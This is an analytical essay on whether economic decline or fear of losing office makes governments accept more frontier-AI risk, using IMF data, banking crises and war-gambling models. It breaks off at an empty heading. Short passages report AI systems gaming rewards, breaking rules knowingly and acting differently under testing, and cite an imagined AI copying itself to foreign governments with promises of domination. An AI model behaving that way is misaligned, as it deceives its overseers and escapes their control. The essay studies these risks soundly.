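# Does Economic Decline Make Governments Take More Risk in the Race for Frontier AI?

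## What the question asks and who is losing economic ground

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Private companies do most of that work, but governments decide what testing the law requires, when new rules take effect and how much public money goes to speed or to safety. Many politicians now describe the work as a race between countries, chiefly the United States and China. Political scientists have long argued over whether governments in economic trouble behave more recklessly than prosperous ones. The question for AI is whether leaders who face slowing growth, or doubts about their right to rule, accept more danger to get ahead.

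Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. A system that escaped its developers in one country would threaten people in every other, so one careless government near the front of the race is enough to endanger the rest.

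Safety tolerance here means the level of AI danger a government accepts, as seen in the rules, tests, delays and spending it requires or drops. If economic decline raises safety tolerance, the greatest danger in an AI race may come from a weakening competitor rather than from the leader. Policies that damage a rival's economy would then make that rival more willing to accept AI danger, an effect their supporters seldom consider.

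No study has directly measured how economic decline affects frontier AI safety. Rendall and colleagues discuss two related conjectures about situations nobody has observed. They suggest that automated nuclear decisions "might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground", and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI system sending copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising them world domination. Firmer evidence has to come from related fields, such as research on diversionary conflict (a foreign dispute that leaders start or escalate to win support at home) and the safety record of older technologies, and it applies only partly to AI.

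### Four conditions that people run together

"Decline" can mean at least four things, and a country can suffer one without the others.

Relative decline is a fall in a country's share of world output or power. It can happen while the economy grows, because the country's share of output changes at roughly its own growth rate minus the world's. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the data annex to its April forecasts, American output grew by 2.1 percent in 2025 and world output by 3.4 percent. A gap of 1.3 percentage points lowers the American share of world output by about a fifth of a percentage point a year, a decline most Americans would not have noticed in 2025.

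A growth slowdown is a long fall in a country's growth rate compared with its own recent past. China is the clearest case. Its growth averaged 8.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017 and fell to 5.0 percent in 2025. That is still well above the world's rate, so China's share of the world economy has continued to grow.

A recession is shorter and sharper, with output shrinking, usually for a few quarters. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, output fell by 10.0 percent in Britain and 5.5 percent in the EU, then grew by 8.5 and 6.4 percent in 2021. A recession can ruin a leader's chances at the next election while leaving the country's long-run position about the same.

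The fourth condition, a leader's fear of losing office, describes a person or ruling group rather than an economy. It depends on the selectorate, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy these are mostly voters, while in a one-party state they may be a few hundred officials and generals. A leader can feel safe in a stagnant economy if the selectorate is loyal, or fear losing office during a boom.

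Performance legitimacy, the acceptance of a government because it delivers results such as rising incomes, links the economy to that fear. Governments also draw legitimacy from elections, religion, tradition and nationalism. One that relies mostly on results is vulnerable even when growth is high by international standards, because growth can still fall short of what the government has taught its citizens to expect. Elected leaders need results too, but disappointed voters can replace a prime minister and keep the constitution. Without competitive elections, disappointment with the leader is harder to separate from disappointment with the system. That is one reason to expect a slowdown to worry Beijing more than the same slowdown would worry London, though we can't infer from it how worried leaders will act.

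### The figures for six economies

The growth rates in the table come from the IMF. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026) calculates the shares of world output from IMF data of the same month. Purchasing power parity values each country's output by what money buys there, which removes the effect of exchange-rate swings. The paper gives no EU total, so the EU's share here is the sum for its four largest economies, Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

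| Economy | Average yearly growth, 2008–17 (%) | Growth, 2025 (%) | Growth, 2026 forecast (%) | Share of world output, 2010 → 2025 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 12.7 → 19.6 | +6.9 |
| United States | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 17.1 → 14.6 | −2.5 |
| EU | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 11.2 → 8.2 (four largest members) | −3.0 |
| Britain | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 → 2.2 | −0.5 |
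| Japan | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.0 → 3.3 | −1.7 |
| Russia | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 | −0.1 |

Every economy here except China has lost share of world output since 2010, although Russia's loss is too small to mean much. Japan lost a third of its share, the four EU economies more than a quarter, Britain nearly a fifth and the United States about a seventh. Official figures for the whole EU also show a decline. In 2017 the three largest economies were almost level, with China at 16.4 percent of world output, the United States at 16.3 and the EU at 16.0, according to *China, US and EU are the largest economies in the world*, a release from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute (NSI). By 2021 China had risen to 18.9 percent, while the United States had fallen to 15.5 and the EU to 15.2, according to the NSI's *EU represented 15.2% of the world's GDP in 2021*.

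The growth columns need more care. The average for 2008–17 takes in the global financial crisis, which flattened growth in the rich countries, so the United States, the EU and Japan all look livelier in 2025 than they did a decade ago. Take 2018 as the starting point and the picture turns around. American growth was 3.0 percent that year, the EU's 2.3, Britain's 1.6, Russia's 2.8 and China's 6.8. Against that baseline five of the six have slowed, and only Japan, at 0.8 percent in 2018, has sped up. Anyone who claims that a slowdown changed a government's AI policy therefore has to name the baseline, since for the United States, the EU and Britain the choice of starting point decides whether there was a slowdown at all. China and Russia slowed on either count, and Japan sped up on both. (Annual growth also leaves out other strains, such as China's weak quarters and the American federal debt.)

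China's share is still rising, but much more slowly than before. It rose by 5.8 points between 2010 and 2020 and by 1.1 points between 2020 and 2025, and the IMF projects it will gain only 0.8 more by 2030. The IMF expects China to grow by 3.3 percent in 2031 and the world by 3.1 percent, which would mean China's share had almost stopped growing by then. Some international relations scholars use the term "peaking power" for a great power in this position, whose fast rise has slowed sharply but which is not yet weak.

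For the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, who is losing ground also depends on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, the United States still produced about 26 percent of world output in 2025, far above its 14.6 percent at purchasing power parity. China's economy, also at market rates, fell from about 71 percent of the size of America's in 2020 to about 64 percent in 2025. Officials in Washington using purchasing power parity and officials in Beijing using market rates could therefore each conclude that their own country is losing ground to the other. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to how much a country produces, while market rates come closer to showing what it can buy abroad, including chips. A theory about how leaders respond to decline depends on the decline they perceive, and it is hard to know which figures they have in mind.

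The country figures date from April 2026. According to Euronews' *IMF forecasts 3.1% global growth in 2026, with eurozone at 1.1%* (2026), the IMF's October update put 2026 growth at 3.1 percent for the world and 1.1 percent for the euro area. Both figures match April's. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reported that the IMF also warned with the update that the AI boom and soaring energy costs are widening economic divides. Cause can therefore run both ways. A country may fall behind in AI because its economy is weak, or its economy may look weak partly because it fell behind in AI, and simply comparing growth rates with AI policies cannot show which is happening.

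### What a gamble is, and what it means in AI

A gamble has an average result and a variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around that average.

Suppose a tenant has $500 and must pay $1,000 by morning or lose the apartment. Keeping the money gives an average of $500 and a variance of zero. The tenant could instead bet it all on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. The tenant would then end up with $1,000 about 47 percent of the time and with nothing otherwise. The average is 18/38 × $1,000, or about $474, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $499. The bet is slightly worse on average and much more spread out, but it is the only way to keep the apartment, because a tenant with $500 loses it just as a tenant with nothing does. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, which means choosing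 a risky course, even one that is bad on average, because only a lucky outcome would save the person who chooses.

A government can gamble on frontier AI in several ways. It may let companies release a system after less testing, or let them start training a more powerful one before anybody understands how the last one failed. It may delay rules it has already written. In the most extreme case, it may knowingly accept some chance that developers lose control of a system. Rendall and colleagues explain where that chance comes from. Developers train systems by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Frontier systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and some adjust their behavior. Shortening the tests therefore adds to doubts that would remain even after full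 testing.

The comparison with the tenant fails in two ways. The tenant risks only their own money, while a leader who gambles on AI gets much of the benefit (growth, military strength, another term in office) and shares the worst outcome with everyone alive. The tenant also knows the odds at roulette, but nobody knows the odds for AI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but most did not. When experts are this divided, a leader who wants to go ahead can find a respectable forecast that makes it look safe.

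### How to observe safety tolerance

Outsiders can judge a government's safety tolerance by its laws, its deadlines and the public bodies that test AI systems. The law determines which systems are covered, what a developer must do before training or release, and whether any official can stop a release. A government can also leave a law's text alone and postpone the date it takes effect. A delay is weaker evidence than a repeal, since it may only mean that the technical standards were not ready. For testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, it matters whether they see a model before its release, whether they may publish what they find, and whether they keep their staff when budgets shrink.

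Budgets are the easiest evidence to misread, because higher spending on AI does not by itself show that a government accepts more danger. The money may pay for hospital software, data centers or safety research, and rich, confident governments also spend heavily. The balance between spending on capability and spending on testing is more informative. If capability spending triples while testing spending stays flat, each new system gets less scrutiny, even if no minister decided to lower a standard.

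Unchanged rules raise a similar problem. A test that was adequate for the systems of 2023 may be far too weak for those of 2026, so a government that changes nothing ends up accepting more danger as the technology advances. This drift would happen whether or not the economy was doing well. To attribute it to economic trouble, one would have to show that governments in economic trouble drift further than others.

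Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so underestimate the danger of losing control. A government that sees no danger is mistaken rather than gambling. The best evidence of a gamble would be a government describing a danger in its own documents, requiring a precaution against it, and then dropping the precaution when its economy or its hold on power weakened.

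### Four answers

On one view, insecure leaders accept more AI danger because they expect to lose office unless they achieve a spectacular success. A second view is that peaking powers grow bolder because they expect their position to worsen and would rather act while they are strong. A third view is nearly the opposite: economic decline makes governments cautious or even hostile toward new technology, as they turn to retrenchment (cutting foreign commitments and spending to match reduced means) and to protecting the remaining jobs. A fourth view is that the AI danger a government will accept depends mainly on its race standing, meaning how far the country is ahead of or behind its rivals in AI capability, and that the state of the economy has little additional effect.

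These views lead to different expectations about the six economies. If fear of losing office matters most, tolerance of safety risks should change with elections and leadership struggles, whatever the growth rate. If peaking matters most, China should stand out, and it should have become more permissive as its growth slowed. If the third view is right, Japan and the large EU economies should be the most cautious, because they have lost the most share. If standing in the race matters most, China and the United States, which Rendall and colleagues place at the forefront of AI development, should treat safety similarly whenever the gap between them is small, even though one has been gaining share of world output and the other losing it.

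## The view that insecure leaders gamble to keep office

Banking offers a simple example of how someone close to ruin can gain from a bad bet. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has loans worth only $95 million. If the owners run it cautiously, they get nothing and the deposit insurer loses $5 million. The owners could instead put the money into property projects with a 40 percent chance of ending up worth $115 million and a 60 percent chance of ending up worth $60 million. The projects are a bad investment, worth only $82 million on average. But unlike the tenant at the roulette wheel, the owners are betting someone else's money. They keep the $15 million that remains if the projects succeed, so their expected profit rises from zero to $6 million, while the insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $24 million.

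American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers, faced this choice in the early 1980s. They held long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, and when interest rates rose sharply, they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 415 associations with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the industry's insurance fund held, and the government kept them open. Regulators had already cut the capital an association needed from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent, and a new law let associations lend developers the full appraised value of a project.

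Between 1982 and 1985 the savings and loan industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as those of banks, and insolvent associations grew along with healthy ones. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, paid above-market rates to attract large deposits, and its assets grew from about $13 million in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. It failed in March 1984. The authorities closed 1,043 associations between 1986 and 1995. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Gambling doesn't explain all of the increase from $25 billion, because fraud also added to the losses and a slump in property prices hurt careful lenders too.

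Officials also took a risk by waiting to close insolvent associations. Many believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, and closing the associations would have added to the federal deficit. Rates fell in 1983 and many traditional associations returned to profit, but others lost far more during the delay.

Most troubled commercial banks behave more cautiously. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied American commercial banks in 1985–94 and 2005–14. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for capital and for a measure of how large a loss it could absorb. In the year after falling into distress, these banks on average reduced their lending, cut dividends, lowered the rates they paid depositors and raised capital. Their managers had reasons to be careful,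 such as their own reputations, the threat of a run and the chance that regulators would step in. The savings associations had a much weaker regulator, which generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984. But supervision can't fully explain the difference, because Ben-David and colleagues found similar caution among commercial banks before and after Congress tightened the banking rules in 1991. They also cite studies that do find gambling, including one of Icelandic banks that refinanced loans to their own owners after the financial turmoil of August 2007.

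People close to ruin have a motive to gamble, but other interests can outweigh it. Heads of government have such interests too, including keeping the respect of party colleagues and securing a place in history.

### Leaders whom citizens judge by results

Political scientists apply the same reasoning to leaders at war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat citizens as an employer and the head of government as an employee who knows far more about the job. Citizens would like to punish leaders who start reckless wars, but they lack the information the leader had, so they can judge a war only by how it turned out. The best they can do is remove leaders whose wars go badly.

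This rule deters some reckless wars, but it has two drawbacks. It sometimes removes a leader who made the best decision in a hard case and was unlucky. It also gives a losing leader a reason to keep fighting when citizens would stop if they knew what the leader knows. Suppose that stopping now would mean a modest defeat. The leader expects to lose office after either a modest defeat or a crushing one, and so continues the war, with little to lose personally and some chance of victory.

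Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*. In their model, supporters learn about their leader over time, and democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble when they become more likely to lose office.

Voters would have the same trouble judging AI policy. Suppose a government drops a safety test, and this creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster. The decision will look sensible 19 times out of 20. A government that keeps the test accepts a delay and gets no credit for preventing a disaster. Voters who judge by results will therefore favor the careless leader most of the time, and this bias grows as the disaster becomes rarer and larger.

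The comparison with war is weaker in terms of information. A head of government usually knows much more than the public about how a war is going. With frontier AI, the companies that build the systems know the most, and a prime minister may know little more than voters do.

### A model in which nobody hides anything

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can have reason to gamble even when everyone has complete information. In their model, this happens because supporters can't credibly promise to forgive a bad result. Once it arrives, they have no reason to keep the leader, and the leader knows this in advance.

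Let x be the outcome of a dispute for the country, from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). The selectorate has n members, and each of them supports the leader with probability s(x), which rises as the outcome improves. The leader keeps office if more than half of them do. The expected number of supporters is n times s(x), and the actual number varies around that by chance. The leader's chance of keeping office is then approximately

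u(x) = Φ[√n(s(x) − 1/2)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It gives the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below the number in the brackets. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ approaches 0 for strongly negative numbers and 1 for strongly positive ones. s(x) − 1/2 is the gap between the support the leader expects and the half the leader needs. The formula includes the factor √n because chance matters less in a large group, so a given shortfall in expected support is more dangerous to the leader when more people are deciding.

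A graph of u against x is S-shaped. If the outcome is terrible, the leader is almost sure to fall, and a slightly better outcome barely helps. Around the point where half the selectorate supports the leader, small changes in the outcome matter a lot. Well above that point the leader is safe, and further success adds little. On the lower part of the S the curve steepens as it rises, so a good surprise adds more to the leader's chances than an equally large bad surprise takes away, and the leader gains from variance. On the upper part the curve flattens as it rises, so variance lowers the leader's chances.

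When n = 200 and s(x) = x, the square root of n is about 14.1. For an outcome of 0.45, the value in the brackets is therefore 14.1 × (−0.05), or about −0.71, and the leader survives with probability 0.24. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

| Outcome for the country | Average outcome | Leader's chance of keeping office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for certain | 0.45 | 0.24 |
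| Even chance of 0.35 or 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Even chance of 0.25 or 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 for certain | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Even chance of 0.45 or 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

A leader who expects 0.45 improves their chances by more than half by accepting an even gamble around that value, while a leader who expects 0.55 would be foolish to do the same. The two can have the same character and information and differ only in which side of the threshold they are on.

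The gamble between 0.25 and 0.55 falls outside the published model, in which every gamble has the same average as the outcome it replaces. Goemans and Fey make that assumption for simplicity and expect their results to extend to leaders who accept a lower average in exchange for more variance. In this example, as they expect, the country does worse on average, but the leader's chance of staying in office is much better than with the safe course and almost as good as with the fair gamble. The leader already loses office nearly every time at an outcome of 0.35, so lowering it to 0.25 barely reduces that chance.

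If the leader can choose any gamble with the same average outcome, they choose a more extreme one. The appendix to *Risky but Rational* gives a method for finding the gamble that is best for the leader. In this example, it is a 73 percent chance of an outcome of about 0.61 and a 27 percent chance of zero, the worst outcome for the country. This raises the leader's chance of staying in office to 0.69. If the average may also fall, the leader still prefers this kind of gamble to a certain 0.45 until the chance of the worst outcome reaches about 75 percent. The leader accepts so much danger because, in the model, nothing is worse for them than losing office, however badly the country does.

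These figures depend heavily on the size of the selectorate. With 20 members, the even gamble between 0.35 and 0.55 raises the leader's chances only from 0.41 to 0.42. With 2,000 it raises them from 0.01 to 0.49. Taken literally, this would mean that a leader who answers to a small committee has little reason to gamble, while an unpopular democratic leader has a great deal. But the formula assumes that each member decides independently. Officials follow their patrons and voters follow their parties, so a selectorate of millions may behave like a much smaller one. Goemans and Fey leave the comparison between democracies and autocracies to later research. (Their approximation also makes the curve too gentle. A closer one gives 0.08 instead of 0.24 for the certain 0.45 and 0.46 instead of 0.39 for the even gamble around it, which strengthens the case for gambling.)

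### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the First World War. By the end of 1916 Germany's leaders doubted that they could win on land. The navy proposed sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. This might starve Britain of shipping and force it to negotiate, but it would probably also bring America into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing bet with the country's existence at stake.

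The landowners, industrialists and officers behind the German monarchy had refused to share power with a growing working class. They planned instead to reward the population with conquered land and to make the enemy pay for the war, and many of them warned that a peace without such gains would bring the monarchy down. British leaders could keep support by extending the vote, and in 1918 Parliament passed a reform that more than doubled the electorate. Because Germany's leaders had ruled out sharing power, their survival depended on the result of the war.

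In December 1916 David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, demanded full restitution and reparations, terms that British leaders knew Germany would reject. On January 9, 1917, a council under the emperor approved the submarine campaign, to begin on February 1. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg had noted the day before, "We count upon war with America." When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy replied by asking what he expected by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace. On April 2 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war. By the end of 1918 Germany had lost the war and the emperor had abdicated.

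The submarine campaign was a gamble only if the generals doubted that it would win the war. Otherwise they were simply mistaken. The navy promised to weaken Britain enough to bring it to the conference table before American forces could arrive, and some of that optimism may have been sincere. But General Erich Ludendorff, who pressed for the campaign, did not expect it to defeat Britain. He hoped only that Britain would lose enough shipping to accept what he called a sensible peace. He had also concluded that Germany would lose a long war without the submarines. These views put him close to the position of a leader on the lower part of the S.

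Goemans and Fey chose this case because the stakes were so high, and they acknowledge that it can't replace a test on many cases. It is also weak evidence about economic decline, because the danger to the German monarchy came from the war and class conflict and had little to do with slow growth. The contrast with Britain may be more useful for thinking about AI. A leader whose economy disappoints can often win support without a gamble, through tax cuts, welfare spending or political reform, for example. The theory predicts a gamble on AI only from leaders who have run out of such alternatives or refuse to use them.

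### Fear of losing office or dislike of losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, offers a different, psychological explanation for the same behavior. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or feel they ought to have. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, most participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the same sums were losses, most preferred the gamble, although it lost more on average.

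A leader who sees national decline as a loss might therefore take risks to reverse it even if nobody is threatening to remove them. In Goemans and Fey's model, by contrast, the leader's attitude to risk comes entirely from the rules for keeping office, not from psychology. The German case fits both accounts, since Germany's rulers feared losing power and also felt they were losing the war.

A better test would compare leaders who face only one of the two causes, such as an unpopular president in a booming country and an autocrat with a firm grip on a declining one. The president should take the risks if fear of removal drives the gambling, whereas dislike of losses should lead the autocrat to take them, along with career officials who will keep their jobs whatever happens. Timing could also help distinguish the causes. Prospect theory predicts that people's appetite for risk will fade if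 they come to accept a loss as normal, but a leader whose job is in danger has a reason to gamble for as long as the danger lasts.

Both accounts are hard to test. Goemans and Fey point out that scholars of international relations have struggled to identify a leader's reference point in advance. An official in Beijing could compare China's growth with its own past and see a loss, or with the world's and see a gain. A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the decision can explain any decision. But to test Goemans and Fey's own model, a researcher would need to know what leaders privately expected and how much support each outcome would have earned them, and such information is rare outside archives.

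A long growth slowdown could lead even a secure government to accept more AI safety risk if leaders simply dislike losses. If leaders instead gamble because they fear removal, a slowdown matters only when it threatens their hold on office.

### Whether AI fits the model

An AI gamble can rescue a leader only if it pays off before they lose office. Germany's 1917 submarine campaign, for example, was supposed to force a peace within the year. Growth that arrives in five years doesn't help a president who faces an election in six months, so the hope that AI will one day make public debt affordable is a weak motive for this kind of gamble.

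Credit for a risky decision can come much sooner than its results, however. In the 1980s a savings association could lend a developer $1 million for two years, add $280,000 in interest and fees to the loan and pay itself the $280,000 out of the money it had just lent. According to the FDIC, loan fees made up nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing associations in 1983 and 1984. The owners reported profits long before anybody knew whether the buildings would sell. A leader can likewise take credit for a new data center or a top-ranked national AI system, and the dangers may not show until later. Leaders can earn much of this credit without lowering safety standards, since opening a data center doesn't require canceling any tests. They are most tempted to lower standards when a test or rule is delaying the success they want to announce.

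For this view to apply, the leader must also control the gamble. A president cannot order a private company to make a breakthrough the way the German emperor could order submarines to sea. Governments can drop tests, postpone rules and pay for more computing power, but developers decide how much of the new freedom to use. AI is therefore closer to the decision to keep insolvent savings associations open, in which officials permitted risks that private owners took. Leaders have even less control where courts, legislatures or party colleagues can block them.

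Control also affects who gets the blame. Prorok (2013) argues that leaders have more reason to prolong a civil war if their people hold them responsible for it. A leader who has staked their reputation on winning the AI race may similarly be unable to slow down without admitting failure. A successor who takes over the program can blame that leader and stop.

Goemans and Fey's model fits AI least well in its treatment of the worst outcome. The leader loses only office, even if the country suffers a total defeat. If an AI system escaped human control and killed most people, the leader would probably die too.

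Fear of dying in a catastrophe makes a leader far more careful, but the leader would still accept some danger. With the earlier numbers, a leader expects an outcome of 0.45 and could instead weaken safety rules, which would bring 0.55 unless it caused a deadly catastrophe. A leader who considers death no worse than losing office would accept up to a 68 percent chance of catastrophe. If the drop from losing office to dying is ten times as large as the drop from keeping office to losing it, the most the leader will accept falls to 5 percent. If it is a hundred times as large, the limit falls to 0.5 percent. These weights are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Everyone else would find even a 5 percent chance of dying for one politician's career unacceptable.

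That calculation assumes that leaders are safe after losing office, but many are not. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that exile, jail or death followed about 8 percent of regular exits, such as election defeats, but 80 percent of irregular ones, such as coups. If a leader expects to be executed after a coup, a catastrophe that would also kill them adds nothing to their personal risk, and the limit in the example goes back up to 68 percent. Few leaders are in such an extreme position, since exile and prison are better than death. Goemans argues that starting a conflict to stay in power makes sense only for leaders who fear an irregular removal, which could explain why statistical tests of insecure leaders have produced mixed results.

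Other research also suggests that a dangerous exit encourages gambling. In 1998 Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, for crimes committed in office, and leaders with similar records learned that exile might not protect them. Krcmaric found that such leaders became less likely to go into exile afterward and that civil conflicts lasted longer. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argued that democracies and dictatorships both tend to settle losing wars. Mixed regimes, which contain several competing groups but shut much of the population out of power, were the most inclined to fight on. All of this evidence comes from wars, where a leader can often see defeat approaching, while an AI disaster might come without warning.

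The theory fits smaller AI disasters better than human extinction. A badly tested system might help criminals shut down hospitals or cause a financial crash, but the leader who allowed its release would still be alive and would, at worst, lose office. These disasters resemble the outcome of 0.25 in the example, which is much worse for the country than 0.35 but hardly worse for a leader who was going to lose power anyway.

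## The view that slowing great powers grow bolder

Some political scientists trace reckless choices to a country's prospects rather than to one leader's career. Michael Beckley of Tufts University developed this view, partly with Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been peaking powers, which are still strong enough to act boldly but expect to be weaker later. A rising power with a booming economy can wait, while a power deep in decline usually has to retrench.

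In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a paper for the Wilson Center, Beckley looks at great powers whose economies grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the following decade. Beckley counts nearly a dozen such cases and writes that none "quietly accepted a new normal of slower growth." The paper describes seven of them.

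| Country and time of slowdown | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Suppressed strikes, raised tariffs | Built a large navy, fought Spain, took the Philippines and Puerto Rico |
| Russia, around 1900 | Put about 70 percent of the empire under martial law by 1905 | Occupied Manchuria and parts of Korea |
| Japan, between the world wars | Turned to authoritarian rule | Waged wars of conquest |
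| Germany, between the world wars | Turned to authoritarian rule | Waged wars of conquest |
| France, 1970s | None described | Kept 14,000 troops in former African colonies, intervened a dozen times in two decades |
| Japan, 1970s | Lent heavily to struggling companies | Quintupled foreign investment, patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles away |
| Russia, after 2008 | Jailed dissidents, banned foreign NGOs | Pressed neighbors to join a trade bloc, annexed Crimea |

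### From slowdown to expansion

In Beckley's account, years of fast growth enlarge a government's ambitions, raise citizens' expectations and alarm foreign rivals. When growth then slows for a long time, leaders fear unrest at home and worry that rivals will exploit their weakness. They could respond with reforms, such as better schools or public health care, which would let families save less and spend more. But reforms are expensive and take years to work. Expansion abroad looks easier because it could bring new markets and raw materials and rally citizens behind the government. Leaders therefore suppress dissent and expand abroad while they still can.

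The fear of unrest overlaps with the theory of insecure leaders, since a ruler who fears an uprising fears losing office. The fear of foreign rivals is separate from that theory, because even a ruler with no opponents at home would feel it.

Two conditions make violence more likely. If foreign markets are closed, a slowing power cannot use trade to recover and may try to seize what it needs. If the state owns or steers the largest companies, it has a stake in protecting them and finding them new markets. Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, adds that autocrats can reserve the gains from expansion for a small elite and make everyone else bear the burden through taxes, higher prices and conscription. Imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and today's Russia all had state-dominated economies that slowed while foreign markets were closing to them, and all five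 used military coercion or conquest.

### Japan, a case that fits well

Japan rose steadily for half a century after 1868. Its economic growth then fell from 6.1 percent a year in 1904–19 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s, according to *China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021). The Great Depression closed its overseas markets, unemployment soared, and bankrupt farmers sold their daughters. In China, the Soviet Union and a growing nationalist movement were challenging Japanese influence. From the late 1920s the army gradually took control of the government. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, hoping to build a self-sufficient empire.

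Japan's case includes every step of the mechanism, but the slowdown alone did not trigger it. Japan cooperated with the United States and Britain on Asian security through the 1920s, when its growth was slow, and turned to conquest only when foreign markets closed to it. When its growth slowed again in the 1970s, world markets were open, and it expanded mainly by lending and investing. The contrast supports Beckley's point about markets but doesn't prove it, because by the 1970s Japan was also a democracy under American protection.

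Japan's earlier history is harder to reconcile with the theory. Japan won two major wars and gained colonial privileges in China, Taiwan and Korea during its long rise, when, according to the theory, it should have been content to wait.

### Russia, a disputed case

Russia's economy grew by about 8 percent a year in the 2000s, largely because oil, gas and minerals were expensive. The 2008 financial crisis lowered these prices, and Russian growth and President Vladimir Putin's popularity fell with them. Putin then pressed former Soviet states to join a customs union led by Moscow. Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) that the plan was to wall the region off from the rest of the world while lowering its members' barriers to Russian trade. Ukraine resisted, an uprising removed its president, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

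The timing of the war in Georgia weakens a broader version of this account. Brands and Beckley blame the slowdown after 2008 for Putin's invasions of two neighbors, but the war in Georgia took place in August 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis and too early for the slowdown to have caused it. NATO had declared that April that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, which gave Moscow a motive unrelated to growth. The same motive may have contributed to the seizure of Crimea, along with Putin's fear that the uprising in Kyiv would inspire one in Moscow. The slowdown could still plausibly have contributed in 2014, because the Ukraine crisis grew out of a dispute over trade.

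### Copeland on expected decline

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states most likely to start major wars are militarily strong and expect a deep decline that they cannot stop. In Copeland's account, they start a preventive war to avoid fighting later on worse terms.

A made-up example shows why the depth of the decline matters. Suppose victory is worth 1 to a state, defeat 0 and continued peace 0.8, and any war subtracts 0.2. For a state with a 60 percent chance of winning today, war now is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it waits, peace may last, or its rival may force a war later. If its chance of winning will have fallen to 50 percent by then, the later war is worth 0.3, and attacking now is better only if the state thinks a later war is more than 80 percent likely. If its chance will have fallen to 30 percent,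 the later war is worth 0.1, and the threshold drops to about 57 percent.

The state's own growth rate doesn't appear in this calculation, because Copeland's argument is about relative decline, which can happen without a growth slowdown.

Germany in 1914 shows the difference most clearly. Brands and Beckley treat it as a textbook case of a power that had peaked, but they describe no slowdown in German growth. They point to Russia, which was growing fast and adding 470,000 men to its army, and to a military balance that would have become hopeless for Germany by 1916 or 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to "defeat the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory." That is Copeland's reasoning, and Beckley's growth test would not detect it. The test does pick out France in the 1970s, whose growth slowed but which had no enemy about to overtake it. France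 sent troops to Africa but did not start a great-power war.

Both arguments apply to Japan, but at different times. Beckley's helps explain its conquests in the 1930s. The other helps explain its attack on the United States in 1941, the year of the American oil embargo. Japan had a temporary military advantage in the Pacific, but the United States was building a far larger force, so Japan attacked before the advantage disappeared.

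### Objections to the historical pattern

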